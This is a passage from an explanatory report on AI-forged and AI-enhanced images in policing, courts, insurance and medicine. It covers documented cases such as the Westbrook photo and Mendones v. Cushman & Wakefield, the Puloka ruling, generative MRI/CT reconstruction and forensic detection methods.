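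The largest gap in the experiments in the table is that none supplied the patient's clinical notes or earlier images. Zhou and colleagues note that radiologists normally have these to consult, which would quickly expose a scan swapped for somebody else's. An earlier scan would be a strong check against the removal of a tumour it had already recorded, but a weaker check against an added tumour, because real tumours can appear between scans. Mangaokar and colleagues produced a series of X-rays in which a heart seemed to enlarge by stages, and a doctor who reviewed several of them found the progression plausible. An insurer with an X-ray emailed by a claimant may have no earlier scan to compare it with.

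## Which cases of altered medical and police images are documented?

Altered images are documented only when someone detects them, so the known cases tend to involve clumsy edits and careful checkers. The evidence for these cases also varies in strength. A court finding or an admission establishes at least the outline of what happened. Insurers, employers and schools report many more cases but rarely publish the images, so outsiders cannot check their claims. Researchers and journalists have also forged images to show how easy it is, but their demonstrations don't establish how often people do it to deceive.

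Two cases from 2025 can be followed from beginning to end in public records. In Maine, a police department accidentally altered a photograph and eventually admitted it. In California, a judge dismissed a lawsuit because the plaintiffs had submitted fabricated videos.

### The Westbrook drug photograph

In late June 2025 police in Westbrook, a suburb of Portland, Maine, arrested six people at a home on Brackett Street and seized 61 grams of fentanyl and 23 grams of methamphetamine, according to the Miami Herald's *Police apologize after using AI-altered photo to boast about Maine drug bust*. An officer photographed bags of white powder on a countertop with a scale, a spoon and other paraphernalia. The officer asked ChatGPT to add the police badge to the picture, then passed the result to a colleague who ran the department's Facebook page. The colleague posted it on the evening of 29 June.

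Hundreds of people commented, many pointing to malformed lettering and muddled lines. Womack's *Maine PD apologizes after posting AI-edited drug bust photos on social media*, in the *Portland Press Herald*, reports that the department denied on Tuesday morning that AI had generated the photograph. The department suggested that the packaging was foreign and that its maker might have used AI. Hours later both posts had disappeared, and at about one o'clock that afternoon the department published the unaltered photograph with a correction, in which it attributed the changes to a "photoshop app". Captain Steven Goldberg then told reporters that the app was ChatGPT.

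The edited version of the picture turned the English lettering on the packages into nonsense, obscured some items and removed others. Goldberg told the television station WGME that the app had removed some cookie-cutter packaging and rewritten the labels, and that he could not explain what had happened to a spoon and a case. The officer had asked for a change to one corner, but the app regenerated the whole image, as some editors do.

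The altered picture misled the public for less than two days. The department's leaders defended it without comparing it with the original, so they remained mistaken for longer than necessary. They had seen gibberish on drug packaging before, so the gibberish in the picture, the strongest sign of the edit, looked normal to them. The matter ended when the officer showed Goldberg the original photograph and the two of them noticed the differences.

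The department apologised and said it would no longer use AI for social media posts. It also invited journalists to inspect the drugs (*Maine police department apologizes for AI-doctored evidence photo*, 2025). It could do so because it still had both the drugs and the original photograph. If the officer had saved the edited file over the original, the drugs would have been the only check on the picture. But many police photographs show things that no longer exist by the time anyone questions the image, such as a bruise or the position of a car after a crash.

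### The exhibits in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* was a housing dispute in the Superior Court of Alameda County, California. In March 2025, Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who represented themselves, applied for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) and attached videos, photographs and screenshots. Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that AI had created or altered nine of these exhibits and explained why in an order of 9 September 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) and a commentary by Michael Berman both quote the order at length.

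| Exhibits | What the plaintiffs said they showed | Signs the judge relied on | Her finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6A and 6C, videos | A witness, Geri Haas, speaking | Monotone speech, few pauses, little facial expression, looping footage, mouth movements that did not match the words | AI-made |
| 7, photographs | A man in front of a Ring home-security camera | The man is in colour and the background in black and white; lighting, contrast and sharpness differ too | Materially altered |
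| 35 and 40, screenshots | Group chats on Instagram and on Zoom | Both pictures show what looks like the same app's menu bar; the lettering in exhibit 40 is uneven | AI-made, or at least materially altered |

Unlike the radiologists in most reading experiments, the judge had a genuine recording of the same person for comparison. Exhibit 36 appeared to show the real Haas. The judge concluded that the woman in the other two videos was someone else because her accent, rhythm, choice of words and gestures were different.

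The plaintiffs' answers strengthened the suspicion. At a hearing on 12 June, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or that she could not contact them. On 11 July the judge ordered both plaintiffs to answer questions under oath. Maridol Mendones then declared that videos 6A to 6D all involved AI, but said that Haas had supplied the testimonial.

Kolakowski did not believe her, partly because of the file's metadata, the technical details that a device records with a video. According to the metadata, an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5 had filmed exhibit 6A. Apple's own AI features arrived only with iOS 18 and needed an iPhone 15 Pro or newer. Berman compares this with *Rossbach v. Montefiore*, a 2021 case about a harassing text message in which an expert showed that the plaintiff's iPhone 5 could not have displayed the message's emoji.

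The iPhone argument is weaker evidence than the emoji. It rules out the phone's built-in software as the reason the witness looked robotic, but somebody could have generated the video on another machine and attached any metadata. The judge recognized this problem and assumed the metadata was accurate only for the sake of argument. Elsewhere in the order, she suspected that someone with editing access had added details later, because the metadata included a copyright claim that such files don't normally carry. The comparison with exhibit 36 and the admission that the videos involved AI are much stronger evidence.

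Kolakowski rejected a fine as too light a sanction. She reasoned that excluding the fakes would be "effectively toothless" because she and the defendants might miss other fabricated items. She decided that referring the plaintiffs for prosecution would be both too severe and an insufficient remedy. She chose a terminating sanction and dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claim again. They had contested her tentative ruling but did not attend the hearing on it. TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* reports that she refused in early November to reconsider.

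The judge caught the fakes before ruling on the plaintiffs' request, so nobody won or lost because they were taken as real. But she remained suspicious of four further exhibits and wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. She had caught the fakes by looking and listening closely, which worked because the videos were poor. In *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, Heaton, Cleary and Navin call the main video primitive by current standards. CivAI, one of the organisations behind their article, remade the video and one of the fake chats with an ordinary consumer model, and the results were more convincing.

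Exhibit 7 is the closest in the case to an edited police or accident photograph, because somebody inserted a man into a real camera image. Most accounts of the case concentrate on the videos. The judge did not identify the tool used on the photograph. The man appears in colour on a black-and-white background, which could result from ordinary cutting and pasting. An inpainting program that took account of the surrounding pixels would be unlikely to produce that mismatch.

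So far, AI-generated evidence has been less of a problem with lawyers than with people who represent themselves. Heaton and colleagues know of no confirmed case in which a lawyer knowingly submitted such evidence. They describe *Mendones* as one of the first cases in which a court detected a deepfake that a party had presented as genuine.

### Sick notes, medical bills and a bank balance

The best-proven medical forgery involves paperwork. In November 2026 the Busan District Court in South Korea sentenced a man in his twenties to eight months in prison, suspended for two years, for forging private documents and breaking the Military Service Act. He was a social service agent at a district office, doing civilian work as an alternative to military service. 이 (2026) reported for the regional broadcaster KNN, in *AI로 진단서 위조해 복무 이탈, 사회복무요원 집유*, that he used ChatGPT to forge 41 medical certificates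 between July 2025 and March 2026. He submitted them to get sick leave and missed about 50 days of service.

That is little more than a day for each certificate. Offices tend to file a note for a single day off without calling the clinic, and he went undetected for most of nine months.

A similar case occurred at a middle school in Gyeonggi Province, near Seoul. Park (2026) reports in *Students using AI to fake doctor’s notes and skip school* that the school reviewed the 11 clinic notes a pupil had submitted between May and November 2026 and found that the pupil had altered all of them with AI. This finding rests on the school's own review, which no court has tested. In both cases, one person repeated a small forgery many times, and an institution accepted the documents because each was too minor to check.

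Larger sums are at stake when the altered document is a medical bill. *챗GPT로 진료비 조작해 보험금 1.5억 편취…AI 보험사기, 손해율 변수로* (박, 2026) reports a South Korean fraud in which bills altered with ChatGPT brought in 150 million won of insurance money, about $100,000. People forged bills before AI, but an editor that can match the typeface and background of a real bill removes most of the work.

In a case with no medical element, a 27-year-old man under investigation for fraud used AI to forge a certificate showing a bank balance of 900 million won, when his account held 23 won, a cent or two. He presented it at his detention hearing, where the judge believed it and he avoided custody, according to Financial News' *Man in His 20s Uses AI Forgery to Fool Judge* (2026). Prosecutors discovered the forgery in a supplementary investigation. In November 2026 a court sentenced him to seven years in prison for the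 whole scheme, more than the prosecutors had asked for (이데일리, *잔고 23원→9억원 AI 위조…판사 속인 20대 '징역 7년'*, 2026). Investigators could check the real balance with the bank, just as they could check a sick note with the clinic, but there may be no similar way to check a photograph of an injury.

Police and prosecutors can also act on a forgery. Heaton and colleagues describe a woman in Florida who spent two days in jail, accused of violating a protective order, after her former boyfriend allegedly used AI to fabricate text messages from her. Prosecutors dropped the charges eight months later, and the woman complained that nobody had verified the messages. No court has found that he fabricated them, but the jail time and the dropped charges are not in doubt.

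### What insurers report

Insurers see altered photographs more often than courts do, and some describe individual cases. The insurer LV= told Auto Express about a van driver who submitted a photograph of a damaged front bumper with a repair invoice for more than £1,000. Its fraud team found the same photograph, without the damage, on the driver's own social media profile. This is among the best-supported of the insurers' cases because the original survived and anyone could compare the two.

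Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* lists several more from British claims. One customer used an AI filter to make a designer watch look damaged. Another photographed a damaged car and changed the number plate to claim for it twice. Others used Photoshop to add damage to shoes and the back of a car, or sent in pictures of broken luggage they had found online. Admiral rejected these claims and says many of the images it receives are amateurish. Only some of the examples involved generative AI, so Admiral's phrase "AI-doctored or digitally altered" covers older methods too.

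The law firm Kennedys, which acts for insurers, received CCTV footage of an alleged accident. Somebody had changed the date and time, and the registration number of the car that supposedly caused the accident. Kennedys' *Deepfakes in the insurance market* does not identify the parties. The crash in the footage may have been real, but changing a few characters made it appear to have happened on another day and to be another driver's fault.

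These examples mostly involve property. Kennedys says a fraudster could fake a video of an injury, but its actual example concerns a vehicle. The injury frauds that Admiral describes involved real injuries from extreme sports, which customers claimed came from walking accidents. Fraudsters may have less to gain from altering injury photographs, since an insurer paying for an injury usually asks for medical records too. Insurers may also catch fewer altered injury photographs, because claims handlers are more familiar with cracked bumpers than with three-day-old bruises.

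Insurers also publish totals, which news reports often place beside warnings about AI, but none of these totals is a count of AI-altered images. Aviva (2026) says it sees a growing number of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, but gives no figure. The most widely quoted survey on the subject is in Verisk's *AI Editing Tools Are Fueling a New Era of Insurance Fraud* (2026). Verisk sells data and fraud-detection services to insurers, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

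| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 18,400 claims worth £233 million in 2025 | Aviva | Every suspect claim at all its brands, including staged collisions and inflated repair bills |
| £86.8 million in 2025, up 71% from £50.9 million | Admiral | All the fraud it detected in motor, home and travel claims |
| £1.16 billion in 2024 | Association of British Insurers, as quoted by Admiral | All detected fraud in British general insurance |
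| 99% | Verisk | Insurance respondents who have ever met manipulated or AI-altered documentation |
| 36% | Verisk | Consumers who would consider altering a claim image or document |

The growth figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. Admiral attributes its 71% rise partly to customers exaggerating more and partly to its own better detection, and outsiders cannot separate the two. Aviva's record total for 2025 is not comparable with earlier years because it is the first to include the Direct Line brands, which Aviva acquired that July. Aviva's average suspect claim was worth about £12,700, far more than the van driver's invoice, which suggests that large injury and repair claims account for more of the total than touched-up photographs do.

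Risk & Insurance's *Younger Consumers More Willing to Alter Insurance Claim Photos* reports that Verisk surveyed 1,000 American consumers and 300 claims professionals. The 99% figure is the share of claims professionals who have encountered at least one altered document. A claims handler who saw one doctored receipt in ten years counts the same as one who sees doctored photographs every day. The figure supports the claim that the problem is widespread, but it doesn't measure the share of claims affected.

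The 36% figure also warrants caution, because it covers people with very different edits in mind. Claims Journal's *Study Shows Consumer Willingness to Edit Claim Images* (2026) reports that 52% of the consumers approved of adjusting brightness or contrast and 39% of cropping out the background, but only 15% approved of exaggerating damage and 13% of creating a photograph of damage that never happened. Those last two groups, each roughly one consumer in seven, are prepared to commit fraud, at least in answer to a survey. The survey measured attitudes, so it can't show whether they would do so with a real claim and a risk of prosecution.

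In the same survey, 53% of insurers believed that at least half of the customers who alter claim images do not realise that it may count as fraud. A customer who uses an AI tool to sharpen a blurry photograph of a dented door may send the insurer a dent that the tool has redrawn, a mistake similar to the one the Westbrook officer made with a badge.

### Forgeries made to prove a point

Some of the evidence comes from people who made forgeries themselves. The Asia Business Daily's *Change the coffee price to 6,300 won* recounts how a journalist for the South Korean newspaper gave a chatbot a real medical record, asked for a new one, and had a forgery within minutes. *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud*, from the consulting firm Milliman, reports that experienced professionals were no better than chance at spotting AI-manipulated photographs of vehicle damage. Neither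 the record nor the photographs reached an insurer or an employer, but they show that forging the Busan certificates took no special skill and that the van driver's mistake was leaving the original online.

The evidence on altered research figures is also of this kind. Luo and colleagues made their convincing blots and tumour photographs for a reading test and did not submit them to a journal as findings. Proving a case would typically require the original blot or microscope file from the laboratory, so that an investigator could compare it with the published picture. Without that file, a reader who suspects that a band on a blot was generated can rely only on an impression. Older image fraud often left better clues, because a researcher who copied a band from one blot to another left the same shape in two places, while a generated band is new each time.

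In a well-known case from February 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* retracted a review article within days of publishing it, after readers noticed an entirely AI-generated diagram of a rat with impossible anatomy and nonsense labels. The authors had disclosed that they made the figures with the image generator Midjourney, so they were careless but did not hide the images' origin. The article had still passed peer review, and a plausible blot with one extra band would be much harder to notice than the rat.

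### Scans in hospital archives

None of the cases above involves a confirmed malicious change to a patient's stored scan. The Busan man, the pupil, the claimants and the Mendones plaintiffs all handed over their own files, so nobody had to enter a hospital's PACS. The evidence that someone could alter a stored scan comes from experiments such as Mirsky and colleagues' CT-GAN, which fooled radiologists by adding and removing lung nodules.

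Attacks on stored scans are probably rare, because a person who wants sick leave or insurance money can forge a document at home for almost nothing, while changing a stored scan means getting into a protected system and committing a more serious crime. The likely motives for altering a stored scan are narrower: harming or discrediting a particular patient, extorting a hospital, or hiding a medical error. Staff with ordinary access could do it more easily than outsiders.

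But a lack of public cases would be weak evidence that nobody has done it. The documented forgeries came to light because somebody could compare the picture with other evidence. Westbrook had the original photograph, Kolakowski had a genuine video of Haas, LV= found the undamaged van, and prosecutors could check the man's real bank balance. There may be nothing to compare a tampered scan with. If the patient has never had a scan before, and the altered file has replaced the original in the archive, the record contains no inconsistency.

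The people who see an altered scan are also poorly placed to notice or report tampering. In Mirsky's blind test, the radiologists reported almost nothing odd about scans with nodules removed. If the patient's cancer appeared a year later, the hospital could assume the radiologist had missed it. If a surgeon operated on an added nodule and found healthy tissue, the doctors could attribute it to a false alarm or a patient mix-up. Westbrook's leaders explained away nonsense lettering in their own photograph even as hundreds of people told them it looked wrong. A hospital that found tampering might also keep quiet to protect the patient's privacy, a police investigation or its own reputation.

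A simple calculation shows how much silence is worth. Suppose that $n$ scans have been tampered with around the world, and that each case has a chance $p$ of being discovered and made public, independently of the others. The chance that the public hears of none is

$$P(\text{silence}) = (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 50% and there have been 20 cases, the chance of hearing of none is about one in a million, so hearing of none would be nearly conclusive evidence against 20 cases. If $p$ is 1%, the chance is 82%, and hearing of none would be very weak evidence. Nobody has measured $p$. The blind readings suggest that it is low, at least for removed nodules. It would rise if hospitals kept an untouched copy of each scan and compared the two.

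## When does enhancing an image become altering it?

People who sharpen a blurry photograph usually don't think they are changing the record, unlike people who forge sick notes or car damage. In September 2026 a police employee in Auckland, New Zealand, used AI to sharpen a photograph of a stolen bass guitar that officers had recovered. The bass was a Fender worth $4,299, but the version police posted on Facebook showed the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. Commenters mocked the police for overvaluing what looked like a $600 instrument.

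The fullest account, News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of a report by the broadcaster RNZ, but the Otago Daily Times' *Cops admit using AI on pic posted to their Facebook* also reported the admission. The Auckland employee asked only for a clearer picture, whereas the Westbrook officer had asked for a badge that was not in the scene.

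### Recorded detail and supplied detail

Some processing only applies a fixed rule to what the camera recorded. Brightening applies the same formula to every pixel, and cropping discards the edges. Enlarging works this way too if the program uses a standard resizing formula. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the values 40 and 80, and the program must fit three new pixels between them. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies the closest recorded value. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between the two and gives 50, 60 and 70. Anyone with the original file and the name of the formula can repeat the calculation. Such processing doesn't add objects or markings to the image, but it can still mislead, because a crop can remove context and heavy brightening can wash out a shadow.

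A generative upscaler, by contrast, uses a network trained on a large number of sharp pictures to reconstruct them from degraded copies. The network learns which details usually accompany a given kind of blur. Between the 40 and the 80 it might place a hard edge or a thin bright line, because pictures in its training data often had one there. In *When AI Invents the Pixels*, a column for defence lawyers in *Criminal Legal News*, Richard Resch draws the line between ordinary resizing, which imports nothing from other images, and generative restoration, which does.

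Asking where the new pixel values came from is more useful than two similar-sounding tests. The first is whether the program created new pixels, which Resch suggests asking an expert witness about, but ordinary resizing creates just as many. The second is whether running the program again gives the same result. Many generative tools fail this test because they start from random noise, but a tool that always starts from the same noise would pass it and still invent the same details every time.

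When a video camera moves slightly between frames, each frame samples the scene at slightly different points, so a program that aligns and combines the frames can recover detail that no single frame holds. That detail is recorded information as long as the program takes it from the frames and not from what it learned in training.

### Why sixteen pixels cannot come from one

Enlarging a picture four times in each direction yields 4 × 4 = 16 output pixels for each recorded one. To see how little the recorded pixel settles, run the process backwards. Take a sharp greyscale picture, in which each pixel has one of 256 values, and shrink it by averaging each block of 16 pixels into one. There are 256¹⁶ possible blocks and only 256 possible averages (after rounding), so on average

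$$\frac{256^{16}}{256} = 256^{15} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{36}$$

different blocks shrink to the same recorded pixel. Nearly all of them look like static, and a model that has learned what photographs look like can rule those out. But many realistic candidates remain. If a character on a number plate is only a few pixels wide, an 8 and a B can leave almost the same values, and the difference between them may be smaller than the camera's noise. No program can tell from that frame alone which character was on the car.

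Making the result sharper does not help, and by one measure, mean squared error, it makes things worse. Suppose that a pixel was either 0 or 100 in the real scene, with equal probability, and the blurry recording fits both. A program that averages the two possibilities outputs 50, which is always wrong by 50, so its mean squared error is 2,500. A program built to look realistic outputs 0 or 100. It is right half the time and wrong by 100 the other half, so its mean squared error is 5,000, twice as large. Resch reports that a 2024 study in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, proved more generally that perfect realism requires at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the restoration problem. Viewers can also see from a grey smudge that the recording is ambiguous, whereas a crisp wrong answer looks the same as a crisp right one.

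### *Washington v. Puloka*

The leading court ruling on such tools came in a case where the defence wanted to use one. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a shooting in 2021. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of it on an iPhone, but the video was blurry and low in resolution. According to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*, a summary for law students, Puloka said the video would show him trying to calm the situation and then firing in self-defence. The original was already in evidence, and his lawyers also offered a version that their expert had processed with Topaz Labs' AI video software and then Adobe Premiere Pro.

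That expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, had worked with video since 1993 and acknowledged that he had no forensic training. He testified that the software could "intelligently scale up the video" and add sharpness and smoother edges. He did not know what videos the developers had trained it on or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were opaque and proprietary.

The state called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about equally often for each side in other cases. He said that the enhanced frames had about sixteen times as many pixels as the originals. More damagingly, he found that objects had changed shape and colour, and that the software had removed some information from the original images and added some.

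Fredericks also said that the software had destroyed evidence about the recording itself. Phones save space by storing some frames whole and others mainly as changes from neighbouring frames. An analyst who knows which frames are which can judge how far to trust a small movement or shape in each, but could no longer do this with the processed version. Compression also made the phone's own recording an imperfect copy of the scene, but analysts understand how it works and can allow for it.

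Fredericks contrasted the software with nearest-neighbour and two other resizing formulas that forensic analysts have used for decades and that give reproducible results across several approved programs. He also cited a warning from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), whose members come from law-enforcement agencies, that examiners may struggle to identify and repeat what a machine-learning tool did.

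On 29 March 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough rejected the defence's AI-enhanced video under the test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires the relevant scientific community to generally accept a novel technique before evidence from it is admitted. The result depended largely on which community counted. Film-makers routinely use AI upscaling and might have accepted the tool. McCullough chose forensic video analysts, and found that they had not peer-reviewed the tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* notes that the defence had offered no appellate decision or publication supporting such evidence.

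The judge gave two further reasons, either of which could apply in a court that does not use the *Frye* test. The video failed the state's rule that expert evidence must be reliable and helpful. It also failed the rule that lets a judge exclude evidence whose risks substantially outweigh its value, because it "does not show with integrity what actually happened" and represented what the model "thinks" should be there. SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) quotes the concern that the video would cause "a muddling of eyewitness testimony". A witness who had seen the enhanced video might start to remember it instead of the event.

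The jury saw the original video. It convicted Puloka in May 2024, and he received a sentence of life without parole that June.

### Courts after *Puloka*

A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and this order concerned one program on one record. Still, Resch found no published American decision approving generatively enhanced video as trial evidence by December 2025, and no appellate court had reversed McCullough's ruling. Newman (2024), in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence*, reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the decision but expected that courts might accept similar tools as the technology matures. The ruling leaves room for that. A developer could answer many of McCullough's objections by disclosing its training data and publishing error rates on footage similar to that in dispute, but generating sixteen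 pixels from each original pixel would still limit what the tool could prove.

Published decisions are a poor guide to how often courts see such material. In presenting a report on AI and video evidence, the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) says that people increasingly use AI to clarify real footage and to match security-camera clips with suspects, sometimes wrongly. It also says that how judges and jurors treat video varies widely across the country. The report calls for national standards on which kinds of AI to permit.

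Enhancement is harder to detect when nobody shows the enhanced picture to a jury, but even an inadmissible picture can affect whom the police investigate. Resch warns in *Digital Parallel Construction* that police may use AI enhancement to generate a lead and never mention it in their report. If an upscaler turns an unreadable plate into a readable one, and officers search the car with that plate, the defence may see only what the officers found.

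Resch also anticipates that prosecutors might call an enhanced video a duplicate or a mere visual aid. American federal rules define a duplicate as a copy that accurately reproduces the original, and they generally let a party use one in the original's place. Resch advises defence lawyers to answer that the enhanced video is a reconstruction, which the party offering it must justify as expert evidence, and to make clear that they do not object to the raw recording.

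### Sharpened pictures of real events

Outside court, nobody has to justify an enhanced picture before publishing it. After the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in Utah in September 2025, the FBI released security-camera images of a suspect, and X users asked the platform's chatbot, Grok, to improve them. CBS News found one result that made the man look much older than the 22-year-old police arrested, and PolitiFact described another that resembled the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

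The sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, reposted one of these pictures with the words "Much clearer image of the suspect", although it carried a visible Grok mark. The German broadcaster DW compared it with the FBI's original and found a wristwatch that the man had not been wearing, a meaningless symbol on his cap and a bystander who did not exist. The office later added that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced. The false watch might have discouraged a witness who had seen a man without one from coming forward.

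Altered pictures appeared after each of two fatal shootings by federal agents in Minneapolis in January 2026. The agent who killed Renee Good on 7 January wore a mask in every eyewitness video. Users asked Grok to remove it, and Grok generated a lower face. In NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), Hany Farid, who analyses digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, explains that such tools tend to invent facial details, so a picture can be clear but useless for identifying anyone. Removing a mask is an extreme case of enhancement because the camera recorded nothing of the mouth and chin.

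The name Steve Grove began to circulate with the picture. For *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, Tuquero (2026) spoke to a Missouri gun-shop owner called Steven Grove, who had never been to Minnesota. Strangers attacked him online, and Meta removed his personal Facebook account. The publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, also named Steve Grove, became a target too. Nobody has established where the name came from, so the picture may not have started the accusation. But the shop owner resembled the generated face, which would have looked like confirmation to people who already had the name.

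On 24 January agents killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. Officials said he had approached them with a handgun, while videos from several angles show him holding a phone before agents tackled him and took a gun from his holster. An altered still from one video, in which the phone looks like a handgun, then spread online. Briceño (2026) reports in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* that the altered image, in which one officer has no head, carries the hidden watermark of Google's AI tools and may have come from a request to "enhance" a screenshot. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) also identified it as a genuine frame that someone had enhanced.

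People on opposite sides of the argument used the same picture. Some treated it as proof that Pretti was armed, while Senator Dick Durbin displayed it on the Senate floor as he condemned the shooting. His office told AFP that staff had not realised the picture had been edited, according to *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026). A flattering edit also spread when the news channel MS NOW broadcast a portrait of Pretti from the internet without knowing that AI had broadened his shoulders, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026).

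Fact-checkers could list the invented details within days because the original pictures were public.

### Phones that generate detail when zooming

In the Minneapolis cases, somebody chose to run a picture through an AI tool, but some phones now do this automatically when they take a photograph. Digital zoom enlarges a small part of what the sensor recorded, so it runs into the sixteen-to-one problem, and manufacturers have begun to fill in the missing pixels with detail that AI models have learned from other images.

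In 2023, a Reddit user shrank a picture of the Moon to 170 by 170 pixels, blurred it, displayed it on a monitor and photographed it from across a dark room with a Samsung Galaxy phone. The phone's picture showed crater detail that the monitor had not displayed. Samsung explained that its software recognises the Moon and uses a neural network to enhance the detail. The invented detail does little harm in this case because the same side of the Moon always faces Earth.

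Google went further in 2025 with the Pixel 10 Pro, which zooms up to 100 times and uses a generative model on the phone to rebuild detail at the longest settings. Google said it did not apply the generative step to people, and the phone stores the unprocessed version alongside the processed one. Both precautions matter for evidence, but the first does not cover a distant number plate, a shop sign or an object in somebody's hand. The second does not help if the owner forwards only the better-looking file, because the recipient then has the model's guess without the original recording.

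### Faster MRI and lower-dose CT

Hospitals have a stronger reason than photographers to accept detail added by software. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan can take half an hour or more, and a CT scan exposes the patient to radiation. Software that makes a good picture from less data can shorten MRI scans and lower the radiation dose of CT scans.

An MRI scanner does not record pixels. It measures how strongly fine and coarse patterns of light and dark are present in the body, and a computer converts those measurements into an image. In simplified form,

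$$y = MFx$$

where

- $x$ is the true image, as a list of pixel values;
- $F$ is the Fourier transform, which converts an image into its patterns;
- $M$ keeps the patterns that the scanner measured and drops the rest;
- $y$ is the recorded data.

A full scan of 256 by 256 pixels needs 65,536 measurements. A scan four times faster collects 16,384 and leaves 49,152 unknown. Let $z$ be any change to the image $x$ containing only unmeasured patterns, so that $MFz = 0$. Then $x$ and $x + z$ produce the same data, and comparing the finished image with the measurements cannot show which is correct. Real scanners have several receiving coils, which supply some of the missing information. Fast scans also usually keep the coarse patterns and skip many of the fine ones, so a large tumour leaves a clear trace in the data while a thin vessel may leave very little.

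A trained network fills in missing data with what scans of other patients usually show. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider et al., 2021) describes a competition in which research teams reconstructed brain scans from reduced data. The organisers withheld the full data for 894 scans, so radiologists could compare the reconstructions with the complete scans. One entry, at fourfold acceleration, showed a blood vessel that did not exist. Another, at eightfold, added a bright line resembling a fluid-filled cleft, and a third added a false groove or vessel on the brain's surface.

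Networks can also lose real structures. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) inserted small letters and playing-card symbols into scans as stand-ins for unexpected findings, then simulated fast scanning. Some networks reproduced the letters and symbols, while others blurred them beyond recognition. These were research systems, several of them early designs, so the results show that such losses can happen but not how often they happen in current hospital products.

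Lowering the dose of a CT scan makes the image noisier, and a small, faint lesion can look much like noise. Jensen, Gupta and colleagues (2022) scanned patients with liver metastases at the standard dose and at a dose 65% lower, and used a learned method to reconstruct the low-dose images. *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases* reports that radiologists preferred these images to conventionally processed standard-dose ones, and that detection of lesions larger than half a centimetre was preserved. Detection of the smallest lesions remains in doubt, even though the images looked better.

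The case for these products is that they shorten scans. People move during long scans, and motion blur also hides lesions. Children sometimes need sedation to keep still, and a faster scanner can be used for more patients. Radiologists can also cite direct comparisons. In *Using Deep Learning to Accelerate Knee MRI at 3 T*, Recht, Zbontar and colleagues (2020) had six radiologists read conventional and accelerated versions of 108 knee examinations, and estimated that switching would change the clinical opinion in no more than 4% of cases. Nobody had produced such evidence for the video in *Puloka*. The study covers knee injuries, though, and a method that preserves a torn ligament may still lose a tiny metastasis elsewhere.

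In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration clears most such products through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Makers typically measure noise and sharpness on phantoms, which are test objects with known contents, and have radiologists rate sample images. Phantoms suit older methods well because a simple formula processes a plastic disc and a liver the same way. A trained network may not, so a good score on the disc is weaker evidence of how it will handle a lesion that was rare in its training data.

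## Can software detect that part of an image has been edited?

Most programs that look for edited images are trained networks, and they work best on images that resemble their training data. People usually use them when the original is missing, so they cannot check the program's answer against it. The task has two parts, detection (deciding whether someone altered the image) and localisation (finding where). A claims handler may need only detection, but a radiologist also needs localisation, because knowing only that a chest X-ray was edited leaves open whether the change affected a tumour or a label in the corner.

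### The traces that forensic software measures

Cameras, file formats and image generators all leave small regularities in the pixels. Each forensic method relies on an assumption about the image's history and fails when that assumption is wrong.

One method uses the camera's sensor as a fingerprint. Manufacturing leaves some pixels slightly more sensitive than others, and the pattern stays the same from picture to picture. In simplified form,

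$$y = x(1+k) + n$$

where $x$ is the light that reached a pixel, $y$ is the recorded value, $k$ is that pixel's fixed deviation and $n$ is random noise. An examiner who averages the noise from dozens of pictures by one camera cancels most of $n$ and obtains an estimate of $k$ for every pixel. A region of a disputed picture that lacks the pattern probably did not come from that sensor. The method requires the camera or many pictures taken with it, and it requires pixels that are still in their original positions. An insurer with one emailed photograph usually has neither.

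JPEG compression can also reveal an edit. The format cuts a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block by the strengths of a set of patterns, and rounds every strength to a multiple of some step. Suppose the camera rounds one strength to multiples of 10 and a later save rounds it to multiples of 6. The values 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 become 0, 12, 18, 30, 42, 48 and 60, so 6, 24, 36 and 54 never occur. An object added between the two saves goes through only the second rounding, so all the multiples of 6 can occur there. Software can look for areas that lack the gaps found in the rest of the picture. This works only if the photograph was a JPEG before the edit, and heavy compression afterwards can erase the gaps.

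Other programs estimate how much random noise each region contains and look for regions that differ from the rest. Generated skin or tissue may be smoother than its surroundings. For a patch of $n$ pixels with independent noise on an even background, the relative error of the estimated noise level is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2n}}$$

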